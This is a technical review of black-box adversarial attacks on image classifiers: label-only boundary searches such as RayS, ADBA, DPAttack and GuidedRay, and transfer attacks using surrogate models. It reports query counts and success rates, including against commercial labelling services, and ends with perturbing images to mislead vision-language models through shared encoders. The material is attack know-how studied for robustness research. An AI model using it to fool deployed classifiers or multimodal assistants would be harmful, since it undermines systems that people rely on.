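Boundary Attack (2018) starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It takes a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original image, and keeps the new image if the label is still wrong. Repeating this produces a random walk along the decision boundary that drifts towards the original. The attack works, but a random direction in 150,528 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 1/388 with any given useful direction, and the attack discards the information from failed steps.

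HopSkipJump, from 2020, pools the answers. Standing at a boundary point x_b, the attacker draws B random directions u and estimates the boundary normal, the direction that leads most steeply into the wrong-class region:

n̂ = (1/B) Σ φ(x_b + σu) · u,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The attack takes a step along n̂, then runs a binary search back towards the original image, which gives a new boundary point closer to it.

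If the boundary is flat near x_b, the cosine between n̂ and the true normal is roughly √(2B/(πn)), where B is the number of queries and n the number of input values. For 100 queries the cosine is 0.021, slightly higher than the 0.018 that an attacker who sees scores gets from 50 two-sided differences. An attacker who keeps only the sign of each slope needs π/2 (about 1.6) times as many directions, but each direction takes one query instead of two. The missing scores therefore hardly affect the quality of a gradient estimate at the boundary.

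The attacker needs queries to reach the boundary and stay close to it. A random probe of length 1 moves only about 1/388 towards or away from the boundary, and if x_b is further from the boundary than that, nearly all the probes return the same label. The attacker therefore has to place x_b within about that distance of the boundary, and do so again after every step. The normal also describes the boundary only at x_b, which may still be far from the original image, and the boundary can have a different slope nearer that image.

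Sign-OPT, also from 2020, applies the same method to g. It perturbs the current direction v in about 200 random ways and uses one query per perturbation to check whether g rises or falls. It then adds the perturbations that raise g and subtracts those that lower it to approximate the gradient of g. Relocating the boundary takes another ten or so queries, so each step needs at least 210. A budget of 1,000 queries is therefore enough for only four complete steps, even before counting the search for a starting direction. The gradient estimate used in each step has a cosine of about 0.03 with the true gradient.

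### Flipping blocks of signs

RayS (2020) does not estimate gradients. It searches only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, the corners of the ℓ∞ limit. It starts with +1 everywhere and measures g. Then, like SignHunter, it flips the signs in ever smaller blocks, starting with halves of the image, and keeps every flip that lowers g.

This example of one round uses a linear classifier with eight features and a margin of 0.60. Raising the features one at a time by one unit lowers the margin by 2, 1, 3, 1, −1, −1, 1 and −2, where a negative number means a rise. The attacker knows none of these values. For each direction, g is 0.60 divided by the total fall in the margin per unit of r.

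| Signs tried | Fall in margin per unit of r | g | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + + + + + | 4 | 0.15 | 10 |
| − − − − + + + + | −10 | no crossing | 1 |
| + + + + − − − − | 10 | 0.06 | 9 |

After the first flip, the label at r = 0.15 is still correct, so RayS needs only one query. The second flip gives a wrong label at 0.15, so RayS uses eight more queries to locate the new boundary to within 0.001. Twenty queries have cut the distance from 0.15 to 0.06.

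The next round flips pairs of features, and all four flips fail even though one sign is still wrong. Feature 7 should go up, but it is paired with feature 8, which should go down and has twice the effect, so flipping both gives a worse direction. RayS corrects feature 7 in the following round, when it tests single features. It then reaches 0.05, the smallest distance possible here, after a total of 37 queries.

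### Comparing without measuring

Most of those 37 queries went into binary searches. Wang, Zuo and colleagues, in *ADBA* (2025), avoid most of these queries. Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, and queries both at the current radius r. If neither produces a wrong label, it keeps the old direction. If exactly one does, it adopts that one. If both do, it tries other radii until only one of them produces a wrong label, and that radius becomes the new r.

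The number of queries needed to compare two candidates depends on the radii tried. Let a be the probability that a candidate produces a wrong label at a given radius, and treat the two candidates as independent. The probability that exactly one produces a wrong label is 2a(1 − a), which peaks at 1/2 when a = 1/2. The best radius is therefore the median of the distribution of boundary distances. At that radius, an attempt separates the candidates half the time, so a comparison takes two attempts on average. Each attempt uses two queries, so the average is four queries per comparison, against about ten for the binary search in RayS.

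A variant called ADBA-md, which uses an estimate of that median, needed 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six networks, compared with 4.3 to 4.8 for plain halving. Wang and colleagues read this as support for the predicted four queries, but the support is weak because the averages include comparisons that stop after two queries when both candidates fail.

ADBA never checks the winner against the direction it replaces, so it can replace a good direction with a worse one. In the eight-feature example, with r starting at 1, ADBA finds the good direction (g = 0.06) in two queries, but these establish only that its distance is at most 1. At the next pair of blocks, ADBA swaps that direction for one with g = 0.15, while r falls to 0.25. Wang and colleagues found that the extra check was not worth its queries on photographs, where later flips change only a small part of the direction.

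They ran the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images that each network classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. On the network ResNet-50 they report:

| Attack | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (predecessor of Sign-OPT) | 9.2% | 1,387 |
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 401 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 1,727 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 721 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 332 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 273 |

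HopSkipJump's median looks better than RayS's only because it omits the 87% of images on which HopSkipJump failed. At 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%, while the three attacks at the top of the table stayed below 30% on all six networks.

Sign flipping clearly performs best here, but the ℓ∞ bound favours it. A direction made only of +1 and −1 changes every value by the maximum amount, so it has the largest ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ bound allows. The ranking could be quite different under an ℓ2 bound.

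Label-only attacks have also overtaken some older attacks that use scores. On Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, ADBA-md succeeded on 99.8% of images with a mean of 377 queries. Under the same limit, Bandits, a 2018 attack with full access to the scores, succeeded on 95.4% with a mean of 1,117. The experiments used different images and perhaps differently trained copies of the network, so the exact ratio of query counts means little, but knowing where to search can evidently help an attack more than seeing the scores does.

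### A better start for no queries

ADBA begins with +1 everywhere, and other attacks begin with random noise or an unrelated picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a different team from the one that studied low-rank perturbations, compute a starting direction from the photograph itself. Their attack, DPAttack, does this in three steps:

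1. Divide each colour channel into small square blocks, and write each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. This is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.
2. For each pattern, measure how much its strength varies from block to block across the photograph.
3. Draw random strengths with the same spread, convert the result back into pixels and keep only the signs.

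Photographs vary mostly in their coarse patterns, so the result is blotchy noise in which neighbouring pixels tend to share a sign. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, already close to the bound of 0.05 before any refinement. The median was 0.341 for ordinary random noise and 0.339 for ADBA's starting direction.

The paper's explanation is that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in photographs. Its measurements only partly support this. For ViT-B-32, a transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variability is above 0.8 in all three channels. For ResNet-50 it is above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which matters most to the classifier. A fixed pattern of alternating runs of plus and minus signs, which ignores the photograph's statistics, had a median distance of 0.072,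 almost as good as 0.069, so the blotches probably account for most of the attack's success.

DPAttack then refines the direction with comparisons like those in ADBA, but it treats each unbroken run of equal signs in the starting direction as one unit and flips whole groups of runs, because halves and quarters of the image would cut through the blotches. On ImageNet this reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the block size. When one candidate works and its partner fails, DPAttack also stores the successful one and compares it with later candidates.

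Liu and colleagues tested budgets as small as five queries, on 200 images for ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05:

| Budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed block size | DPAttack, size chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 20.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 37.0% | – |
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
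| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |

The figures for five and ten queries are somewhat optimistic because they use the fixed block size with the highest average success across the budgets, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar classifier would not know. Choosing the size for each image takes about 15 queries, so the last column starts later. From 20 queries upwards, the choice improves success by enough to make up for the queries it uses. With 200 images, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the lead over ADBA at 50 queries is too large to be chance, but the four-point lead at 1,000 queries could be.

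Tests that swapped one component at a time show that DPAttack's blotchy start is of lasting use only with a search that keeps the blotches whole. On ViT-B-32, replacing DPAttack's pattern-preserving search with the ordinary halving search made no difference to its success rate at five and ten queries, so the start accounts for all of its early success. At 300 queries, the same replacement lowered the success rate by 11 points. In a separate comparison at 500 queries on the same network, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from its usual start and 77.0% from DPAttack's. Adding the pattern-preserving search raised this to 85.5%. On a network trained to resist attacks, DPAttack's start lowered the success rate of ADBA's search from 45.0% to 37.0%, whereas the full DPAttack reached 50.5%.

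DPAttack also outperformed ADBA on a very different target, CLIP, which classifies pictures by matching them with text descriptions. At 50 queries, DPAttack fooled a large version of CLIP on 39.5% of images from ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions, against 7.5% for ADBA. Four commercial image-labelling services were no more robust. At the same ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries, and ADBA on 33% to 83%. These services choose from a large vocabulary of overlapping tags, so the figures overstate how serious the errors were if a change in the top tag from "cat" to "whiskers" counts as a success.

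### Why structure saves so many queries

DPAttack's first theorem concerns an attacker who simply draws sign vectors at random until one has a cosine of at least ζ with the gradient. For an input with n values, the theorem says that

m ≥ ln(1/δ) · e^(Cnζ²)

draws are enough to succeed with probability 1 − δ, where C is a constant of at least 1. CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, has 3,072 values per image. For a cosine of 0.1 and an even chance of success, C = 1 gives 1.5 × 10¹³ draws.

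That number is enough, but far more than needed. Unless a few pixels dominate the gradient, its cosine with a random sign vector follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 is 5.5 standard deviations from the mean, so about 47 million draws give a 50% chance of reaching it. That is still more queries than any attacker has, yet RayS and its successors finish in hundreds of queries.

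One reason is that independent draws discard every near miss, while a search that flips one sign at a time keeps each improvement. Suppose the attacker starts from random signs and can tell with one comparison whether a flip helps. If the gradient's values are normally distributed, setting a fraction t of the signs correctly and leaving the rest random gives a cosine of about 0.8t. A cosine of 0.1 needs t = 1/8, or 384 comparisons, plus the queries for updating g after successful flips.

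Blocks reduce the number of draws even further. If the gradient is constant within tiles of 4 by 4 pixels, the 3,072 values reduce to 192 unknowns, and the standard deviation of the cosine rises to 0.072. A cosine of 0.1 is then 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, and eight random draws give an even chance of finding it. The number of draws depends exponentially on the dimension, so a sixteenfold reduction in dimension can cut it from 47 million to eight. Real gradients are less regular, but the calculation shows how much a blotchy starting direction can gain over independent random signs.

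Liu and colleagues try to prove that pattern-preserving search, which follows the blotches, beats repeated halving. Halving has to descend log₂(n/b) levels to isolate a block of b values that share a sign, or about 17 levels for a single value on ImageNet. In their analysis, pattern-preserving search needs only as many tests as there are runs overlapping the block, and they measured an average of about one such run.

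This last measurement is weaker evidence than it seems. Among the largest 2% of gradient values in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, the sign changes at almost every value, so most of these blocks are one value long and would overlap exactly one run whatever the starting direction. The runs average between 7 and 25 values, and flipping a whole run to correct one value also changes its neighbours. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that neighbouring signs agree. The better evidence is that, in experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, the cosine with the true gradient signs rose faster on average with the pattern-preserving search than with halving.

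### Targeted attacks depend on the start

An untargeted attacker can start with almost any direction, because a large enough change usually produces some wrong label. A targeted attacker needs a direction that leads to one particular class, and so usually starts from a photograph that the classifier already assigns to that class and moves it towards the original. This works poorly with sign flipping, because keeping only the signs of the differences between the two photographs discards their sizes, and the resulting direction no longer leads to the target-class photograph.

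*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a direction reaches the chosen class at any distance. With a photograph of that class, it did so for 38.7% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 10.1% on ImageNet, compared with 21.5% and 0.5% with a photograph of another class.

GuidedRay therefore tries many directions. It takes a photograph of the target class, alters it at random (by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise), forms the sign direction and tests a single point along it. If the classifier returns the target class, the attack proceeds as in RayS. Otherwise it discards the direction after one query and alters the photograph again. In the ImageNet experiment the target was DenseNet-121, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.2:

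| Budget | RayS | HopSkipJump | GuidedRay, 1 photograph | GuidedRay, 30 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 15.0% | 17.1% | 36.2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 50.9% |
| 3,000 | 0% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 71.3% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 77.4% |

Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones. In untargeted attacks at a bound of 0.03, GuidedRay and RayS both had a success rate of 67.6%. In targeted attacks on the same network, GuidedRay with one photograph does much worse at 1,000 queries, even with a bound nearly seven times as loose.

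Finding a starting direction is the main obstacle. Given 10,000 queries and one photograph of the target class, GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42.0% of the images, barely more than the 40.2% on which the complete attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. Successful searches took about 1,100 queries on average. Extra photographs require no queries, and they help more than the method itself does. At 1,000 queries, GuidedRay beat HopSkipJump by 6 points with one photograph and gained another 26 points with thirty. Yuan and colleagues gave HopSkipJump only one photograph, so the table does not show how much it would gain from a choice of thirty.

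The paper reports that the one-query test accepts 47.2% of unaltered directions on ImageNet, but this is inconsistent with its line-search result. Every accepted direction reaches the target class by definition, yet only 10.1% of unaltered directions did so when the team searched the whole line. The line search kept pixel values within the permitted range and the formula for the test does not, which may explain the difference. The success rates do not depend on the 47.2% figure.

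Other recent attacks improve the starting image. Targeted Edge-informed Attack (2025) keeps the edges of the target-class photograph and moves the areas between them towards the original image, so the search along the boundary starts closer to the original. An attacker with a surrogate model can also use it to choose starting directions.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attack that searches in the compressed space of an autoencoder. The attack estimates the boundary normal there, much as HopSkipJump does in pixel space, and follows a semicircle to a closer boundary point. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors alone could exceed a tight perturbation bound, so the attack decodes both the altered and the unaltered code and adds only the difference between the two images to the original photograph.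 This largely cancels the errors.

Khine and colleagues also argue that using differences raises the dimension of the search space from k to as much as 2k, which is true of differences between any two decoded pictures. In an attack on one photograph, however, the unaltered code is fixed, so the differences form a shifted copy of the original space and have at most k dimensions. The shift is still useful because it makes the space pass exactly through the original photograph, which allows arbitrarily small perturbations.

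In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the paper reports perturbations one sixth as large as those of earlier methods. It also reports that after 5,000 queries the altered images are almost indistinguishable from the originals on two standard measures of visual similarity. The attacker must first train the autoencoder, but this requires no queries to the target, and one trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and faces. These results measure how small and how well hidden the perturbation is after a given number of queries, whereas GuidedRay's measure how often an attack succeeds within a fixed bound. They therefore do not show which attack is better with 1,000 queries.

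## Why do transferred adversarial examples often fail?

A transfer attack searches for a perturbation using only the surrogate, so one that completely fools the surrogate may still leave the target's label unchanged.

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Let J(x, y) be the surrogate's loss, a number that rises as the surrogate gives less probability to the correct class y. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

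x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes T steps of size ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### Where the surrogate comes from

Anyone can download well-trained image classifiers. An attack with a ready-made surrogate takes just one query, the one that delivers the image.

An attacker who finds no suitable model can train a surrogate on the target's outputs, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). The attacker sends the target a collection of images, records the labels and trains a network to reproduce them. The attacker makes these queries only once and can reuse the surrogate. If training takes Q queries and the attacker attacks N images, the average is Q/N + 1 queries per image.

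In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) trained surrogates to tell two classes apart, using 10,000 target-labelled images per class. At one query per image, Q is 20,000.

| Images attacked | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20,001 |
| 100 | 201 |
| 1,000 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 3 |

These are costs per attempt. If only a quarter of the attempts succeed, each success costs four times as much.

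The real number of queries may be higher still. To get informative training images, the team shifted photographs towards another class and repeatedly halved the shift, looking for two similar images on either side of the target's decision boundary. Each search takes about six queries, so if the attacker keeps only two images from each, Q is closer to 60,000. The target's accuracy fell by only about 5 points more than with surrogates trained without the target's answers. An attacker targeting a single photograph would do much better with a label-only attack such as ADBA, which needed a median of 332 queries on ResNet-50.

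### Why examples transfer at all

If the target's margin is linear, a perturbation of length ε succeeds only if c ≥ d/ε, where c is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the target's best direction, and d is the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified one. The same condition applies to attacks that use estimated gradients. For a transferred perturbation, c depends on how closely the surrogate's best direction matches the target's.

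Even a surrogate with a small cosine can spare the attacker many queries. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker who estimates the gradient from scores needs about 3,000 queries to reach c = 0.1, and a surrogate with that cosine avoids them on every image. But if d/ε is 0.2, a cosine of 0.1 moves the example only halfway to the target's boundary, and the attacker cannot detect this from the surrogate.

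Under an ℓ∞ bound, the success of a transferred example depends on which of the target's gradient signs the surrogate gets right. Suppose the target classifies a four-pixel input with a margin of 0.25, and raising each pixel in turn by one unit lowers the margin by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The attack can change each pixel by at most 0.05.

| Pixel with the wrong sign on the surrogate | Fall in the target's margin | Margin after the attack |
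|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Two of these surrogates get three of the four signs right, but only one of them produces an example that fools the target.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists several explanations from earlier research for why adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks at all. Models trained on the same task develop similar decision boundaries and make errors in overlapping regions. Their gradients are also partly aligned, which helps transfer most where the loss is smooth. Networks may also rely on "non-robust features", patterns in the training images that predict the label but that people don't notice. Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same patterns.

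These explanations are compatible, since two networks that recognise cats by the same fur texture would also have similar gradients for that texture. The experimental support for them is weaker than their number suggests. Djilani and colleagues point out that many of the original tests used simple attacks, large perturbations and models without defences.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind ADBA) compared most of the known remedies under the same conditions. It used 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ bound of 16/255, or 0.063, which is somewhat looser than the 0.05 in most of the query-based experiments. The untargeted attacks below used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are transformers.

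| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| BFA (intermediate features) | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
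| MEF (flat minima) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS (many transformations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Increasing the attack from one step to ten doubles its success rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but lowers it on every other network. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that the other networks don't share, much as a model can memorise its training data. The remedies all try to prevent this overfitting.

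**Momentum** replaces the current gradient with a running sum of gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁,

where μ sets how much of the old sum to keep and the division gives every gradient the same weight. The attacker then steps along the sign of m. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 0.4, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. I-FGSM would reverse direction on the fourth step, but the momentum sum is still 0.9, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. A direction that persists over several steps is less likely to be a quirk of one spot on the surrogate's loss surface.

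**Input transformations** alter the image before each gradient computation. DIM resizes it at random and pads it back to full size. Other methods shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, or mix in a little of another photograph. A perturbation that works on all the altered copies can't depend on the exact position of every pixel. OPS, the strongest attack in the table, combines such transformations with random perturbations and averages the resulting gradients.

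**Feature attacks** target an intermediate layer of the surrogate instead of its output, because networks with different final layers may still detect similar edges, textures and object parts. FIA masks random parts of the image many times and averages the gradients to find the features that matter most for the correct class, then suppresses them. Targeting features doesn't guarantee better transfer on its own. FIA succeeded on only 12.6% of images against ViT, less than plain momentum. BFA did much better by also distinguishing features specific to the surrogate from those that other models are likely to share.

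**Flat minima** are regions where the surrogate's margin stays low for some distance around the adversarial example. Suppose one candidate has a margin of −0.50, but a tiny step away the margin is already +0.10. Another candidate has a margin of −0.20 that hardly changes nearby. An ordinary attack would prefer the first. If the target's margin surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, only the second is likely to work. An attack called RAP therefore minimises the worst margin in a small neighbourhood:

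minimise over δ: max L(x + δ + ν) over all ν with ‖ν‖∞ ≤ r,

where L is the surrogate's margin and r the size of the neighbourhood. MEF follows the same idea but estimates the worst neighbours by sampling.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give this a theoretical basis. They treat an attack as a learning problem in which the attacker trains a perturbation, the surrogates are the training examples and the target is the test. They then bound the expected loss on the target by the sum of three terms: the average loss on the surrogates, the sharpness of that loss around the example, and a measure of how much the surrogates differ from possible targets. (The loss here is the attacker's, so lower is better.)

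Flatness reduces only the sharpness term of the bound. The last term depends on the unknown target model, so the attacker can't compute the bound in advance. Zheng and colleagues try to keep this last term small by choosing surrogates with different weaknesses. The bound explains why flatness may help, but not by how much, and Djilani and colleagues describe the experimental findings on flatness as conflicting.

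The gains in the table require more computing time, not more queries. Many of the stronger methods compute several gradients per step. Wang and colleagues gave each attack the same number of steps but not the same computing time, so the ranking might change if computing time were equal. They also found that several later methods perform worse than earlier ones under the same conditions. The original papers had not shown this because they compared the later methods with weak baselines.

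### Different architectures

With simple attacks, transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer is poor. The Momentum attack fools VGG-16 on 57.9% of images but ViT on only 14.5%. Part of the difference may be that VGG-16 is easier to fool. When Wang and colleagues used ViT as the surrogate with an attack designed for transformers, the examples fooled VGG-16 on 80.3% of images and PiT, another transformer, on only 61.3%. They count every wrong label as a success, even if the target already misclassified the original image, which raises the figures for less accurate targets such as VGG-16.

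One remedy is to attack several surrogates at once, averaging their outputs or losses so that the attack favours perturbations that work on most of them. Wang and colleagues combined ResNet-50 with VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, all convolutional networks. This raised the success rate of the basic momentum attack from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. But OPS reached 90.6% and 96.3% on the same targets with ResNet-50 alone, so varying the inputs can more than compensate for using a single surrogate. Wang and colleagues did not test combinations of the families of remedies.

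### Choosing the class in advance

Targeted examples are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Both networks have to predict the same chosen class, but the regions they assign to the 999 incorrect ImageNet classes may be laid out quite differently around the photograph. With the four-network ensemble, the basic attack's success rate falls from 65.3% for untargeted examples to 0.9% for targeted ones on Swin, and from 32.2% to zero on ViT.

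Better methods recover much of this. The attacks below again used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but ran for 300 steps instead of ten.

| Targeted attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (raises the chosen class's raw score) | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| CFM (mixes in features of other images) | 54.2% | 46.9% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Everywhere (attacks many image regions) | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
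| L2T (learns which transformations to use) | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T, originally an untargeted method, outperforms Everywhere on all four networks, although they describe Everywhere as the state of the art. On Swin, L2T does almost as well as its untargeted version, which reached 86.4% in ten steps.

Against a model trained to resist attacks, these four methods succeed between 0.1% and 0.2% of the time. OPS appears to be an exception at 45.2%, even though it succeeds on only 19.7% of images against the undefended VGG-16. Its rates against the defended models look like those of untargeted attacks, so the team may have counted any wrong label as a success. These rates need checking before anyone relies on them.

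### Robust targets

Adversarial training, the standard defence, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. In the 2026 benchmark, I-FGSM, one of the weakest attacks, has a success rate of 39.7% against the adversarially trained target, which is higher than against any undefended network except the surrogate itself. Taken alone, this result suggests that adversarial training hardly helps.

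Nearly all the untargeted attacks have a success rate of 38% to 51% against this adversarially trained model, however well they transfer to other models. The likely reason is that the success rate includes images the model misclassifies even without an attack. Adversarially trained models are less accurate on ordinary photographs, so these errors probably account for most of the measured success. The exceptions are OPS, at 60.9%, and DRA, at 70.8%. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely.

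*RobustBlack* gives clearer evidence because it counts only changed predictions. Djilani and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images and a much tighter ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, or 0.016. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks they tested, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves several versions of it and attacks them in turn. It succeeded on 90.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 2.9% against an adversarially trained one.

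A better surrogate can help. The GHOST attack creates many variants of one surrogate by randomly disabling units and disturbing the connections that skip layers. Djilani and colleagues ran it with two versions of the same architecture, one ordinary and one robust:

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |

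The robust surrogate makes the attack 15 times as successful against Swin-L, but the success rate is still low, partly because few images have an adversarial example this close to them. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that mostly use the target's own gradients, succeeded on only 26% of images against the same model. GHOST therefore succeeds about a third as often as an attacker with full access when it uses the robust surrogate, and only a fiftieth as often when it uses the ordinary one.

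The robust surrogate made GHOST far less effective against the ordinary ResNet-50. Effectiveness fell by an average of 35 points across all the attacks that Djilani and colleagues tested, including two that refine their examples with queries. LGV lost only 6 points, perhaps because its extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness. Measurements on 1,000 images suggest that the cause is a difference in gradients. The gradients of robust targets are closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures differ.

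### Are robust models better surrogates?

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarially trained surrogates do better against both kinds of target. They used small networks from four families as surrogates and attacked eight larger networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients on the way from a black image to the real one. These are the targets' average accuracies on 2,000 images:

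| Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

With adversarially trained surrogates, robust and ordinary targets both lose between 51 and 52 points of accuracy. Awad and colleagues emphasise the 13.2% as evidence that robust models are especially good at attacking each other, but the robust targets were already 14 points less accurate before the attack. Ordinary surrogates reduce the robust targets' accuracy by only 16 points, which is the more striking result.

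The paper's results therefore agree with those of *RobustBlack* on robust targets but conflict on ordinary ones. Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against perturbations of just 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, eight times as much. Such a surrogate is easy to fool at that bound. In a separate test, an attack of 5/255 lowered the accuracy of their robust DenseNet-121 from 63.5% to 8.1%. Djilani and colleagues used a much more robust surrogate and allowed only 4/255. At that bound, their surrogate may itself resist many of the attacks, which would leave the attacker without useful examples to transfer.

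A mildly robust surrogate may thus have smoother, more widely shared gradients without being too hard to attack. Neither team varied both the perturbation bound and the strength of the surrogate's training, so this remains a hypothesis.

Awad and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for shared features. Attributions for their robust DenseNet-121 highlight the head, body and legs of an ostrich, while those for the ordinary version focus on feather texture and patches of background. If different robust models all rely on the bird's shape, a perturbation that disrupts that shape should transfer widely. The paper shows only a few such maps, so they illustrate this explanation but do little to test it.

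The advantage of adversarially trained surrogates also disappears when the surrogate and target are from the same model family. Adversarial examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for examples from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same happened with the EfficientNet and ViT pairs. An attacker who knows the target's family would therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from that family, at least if the target has no defence.

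### What the attacker is assumed to know

Even when the target is nominally unknown, most transfer experiments use surrogates trained on the same images and list of classes as the target. Jalwana and colleagues list 18 earlier attacks, nearly all tested this way. The ImageNet classifiers in the 2026 benchmark also share training images and classes. An outsider attacking a company's private classifier may not have its training images or its list of classes.

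To measure the difference, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million pictures from the web and trained surrogates on subsets with only a few classes. They then trained a generator, a network that turns random noise into perturbations that work on many images, and tested its output on standard ImageNet classifiers. The figures show how many points of accuracy the targets lost:

| Surrogates | Own data, 14 classes | Own data, 25 classes | ImageNet data, 1,000 classes |
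|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

Shared data and classes raise the scores by 4 to 14 points over the surrogates with 25 classes, which noticeably exaggerates transfer. But transfer doesn't depend on having the target's training set. A surrogate trained on only 25 classes, some of them not in ImageNet, can still help to fool a classifier with 1,000.

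The experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of knowledge. The last column changes the training images and the number of classes, and replaces small surrogates trained by the team with professionally trained ones. The number of classes matters by itself, since going from 2 to 25 on the team's own data raised the accuracy loss with the three-network ensemble from 33.6 to 53.9 points. Some of the remaining gap could come from the missing classes or the weaker training rather than the different photographs. The team also evaluated transfer on only six classes, so the exact gaps may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

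### When the target answers in words

A vision-language model describes pictures and answers questions about them. It has no fixed list of classes, but attackers can still use other models to prepare images for it. Many vision-language models contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers often train these encoders to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, and Wang and colleagues cite this shared embedding space as a reason attacks transfer between vision-language models. The attacker can perturb a photograph until freely available encoders give it nearly the same embedding as a different picture, then send it to the target.

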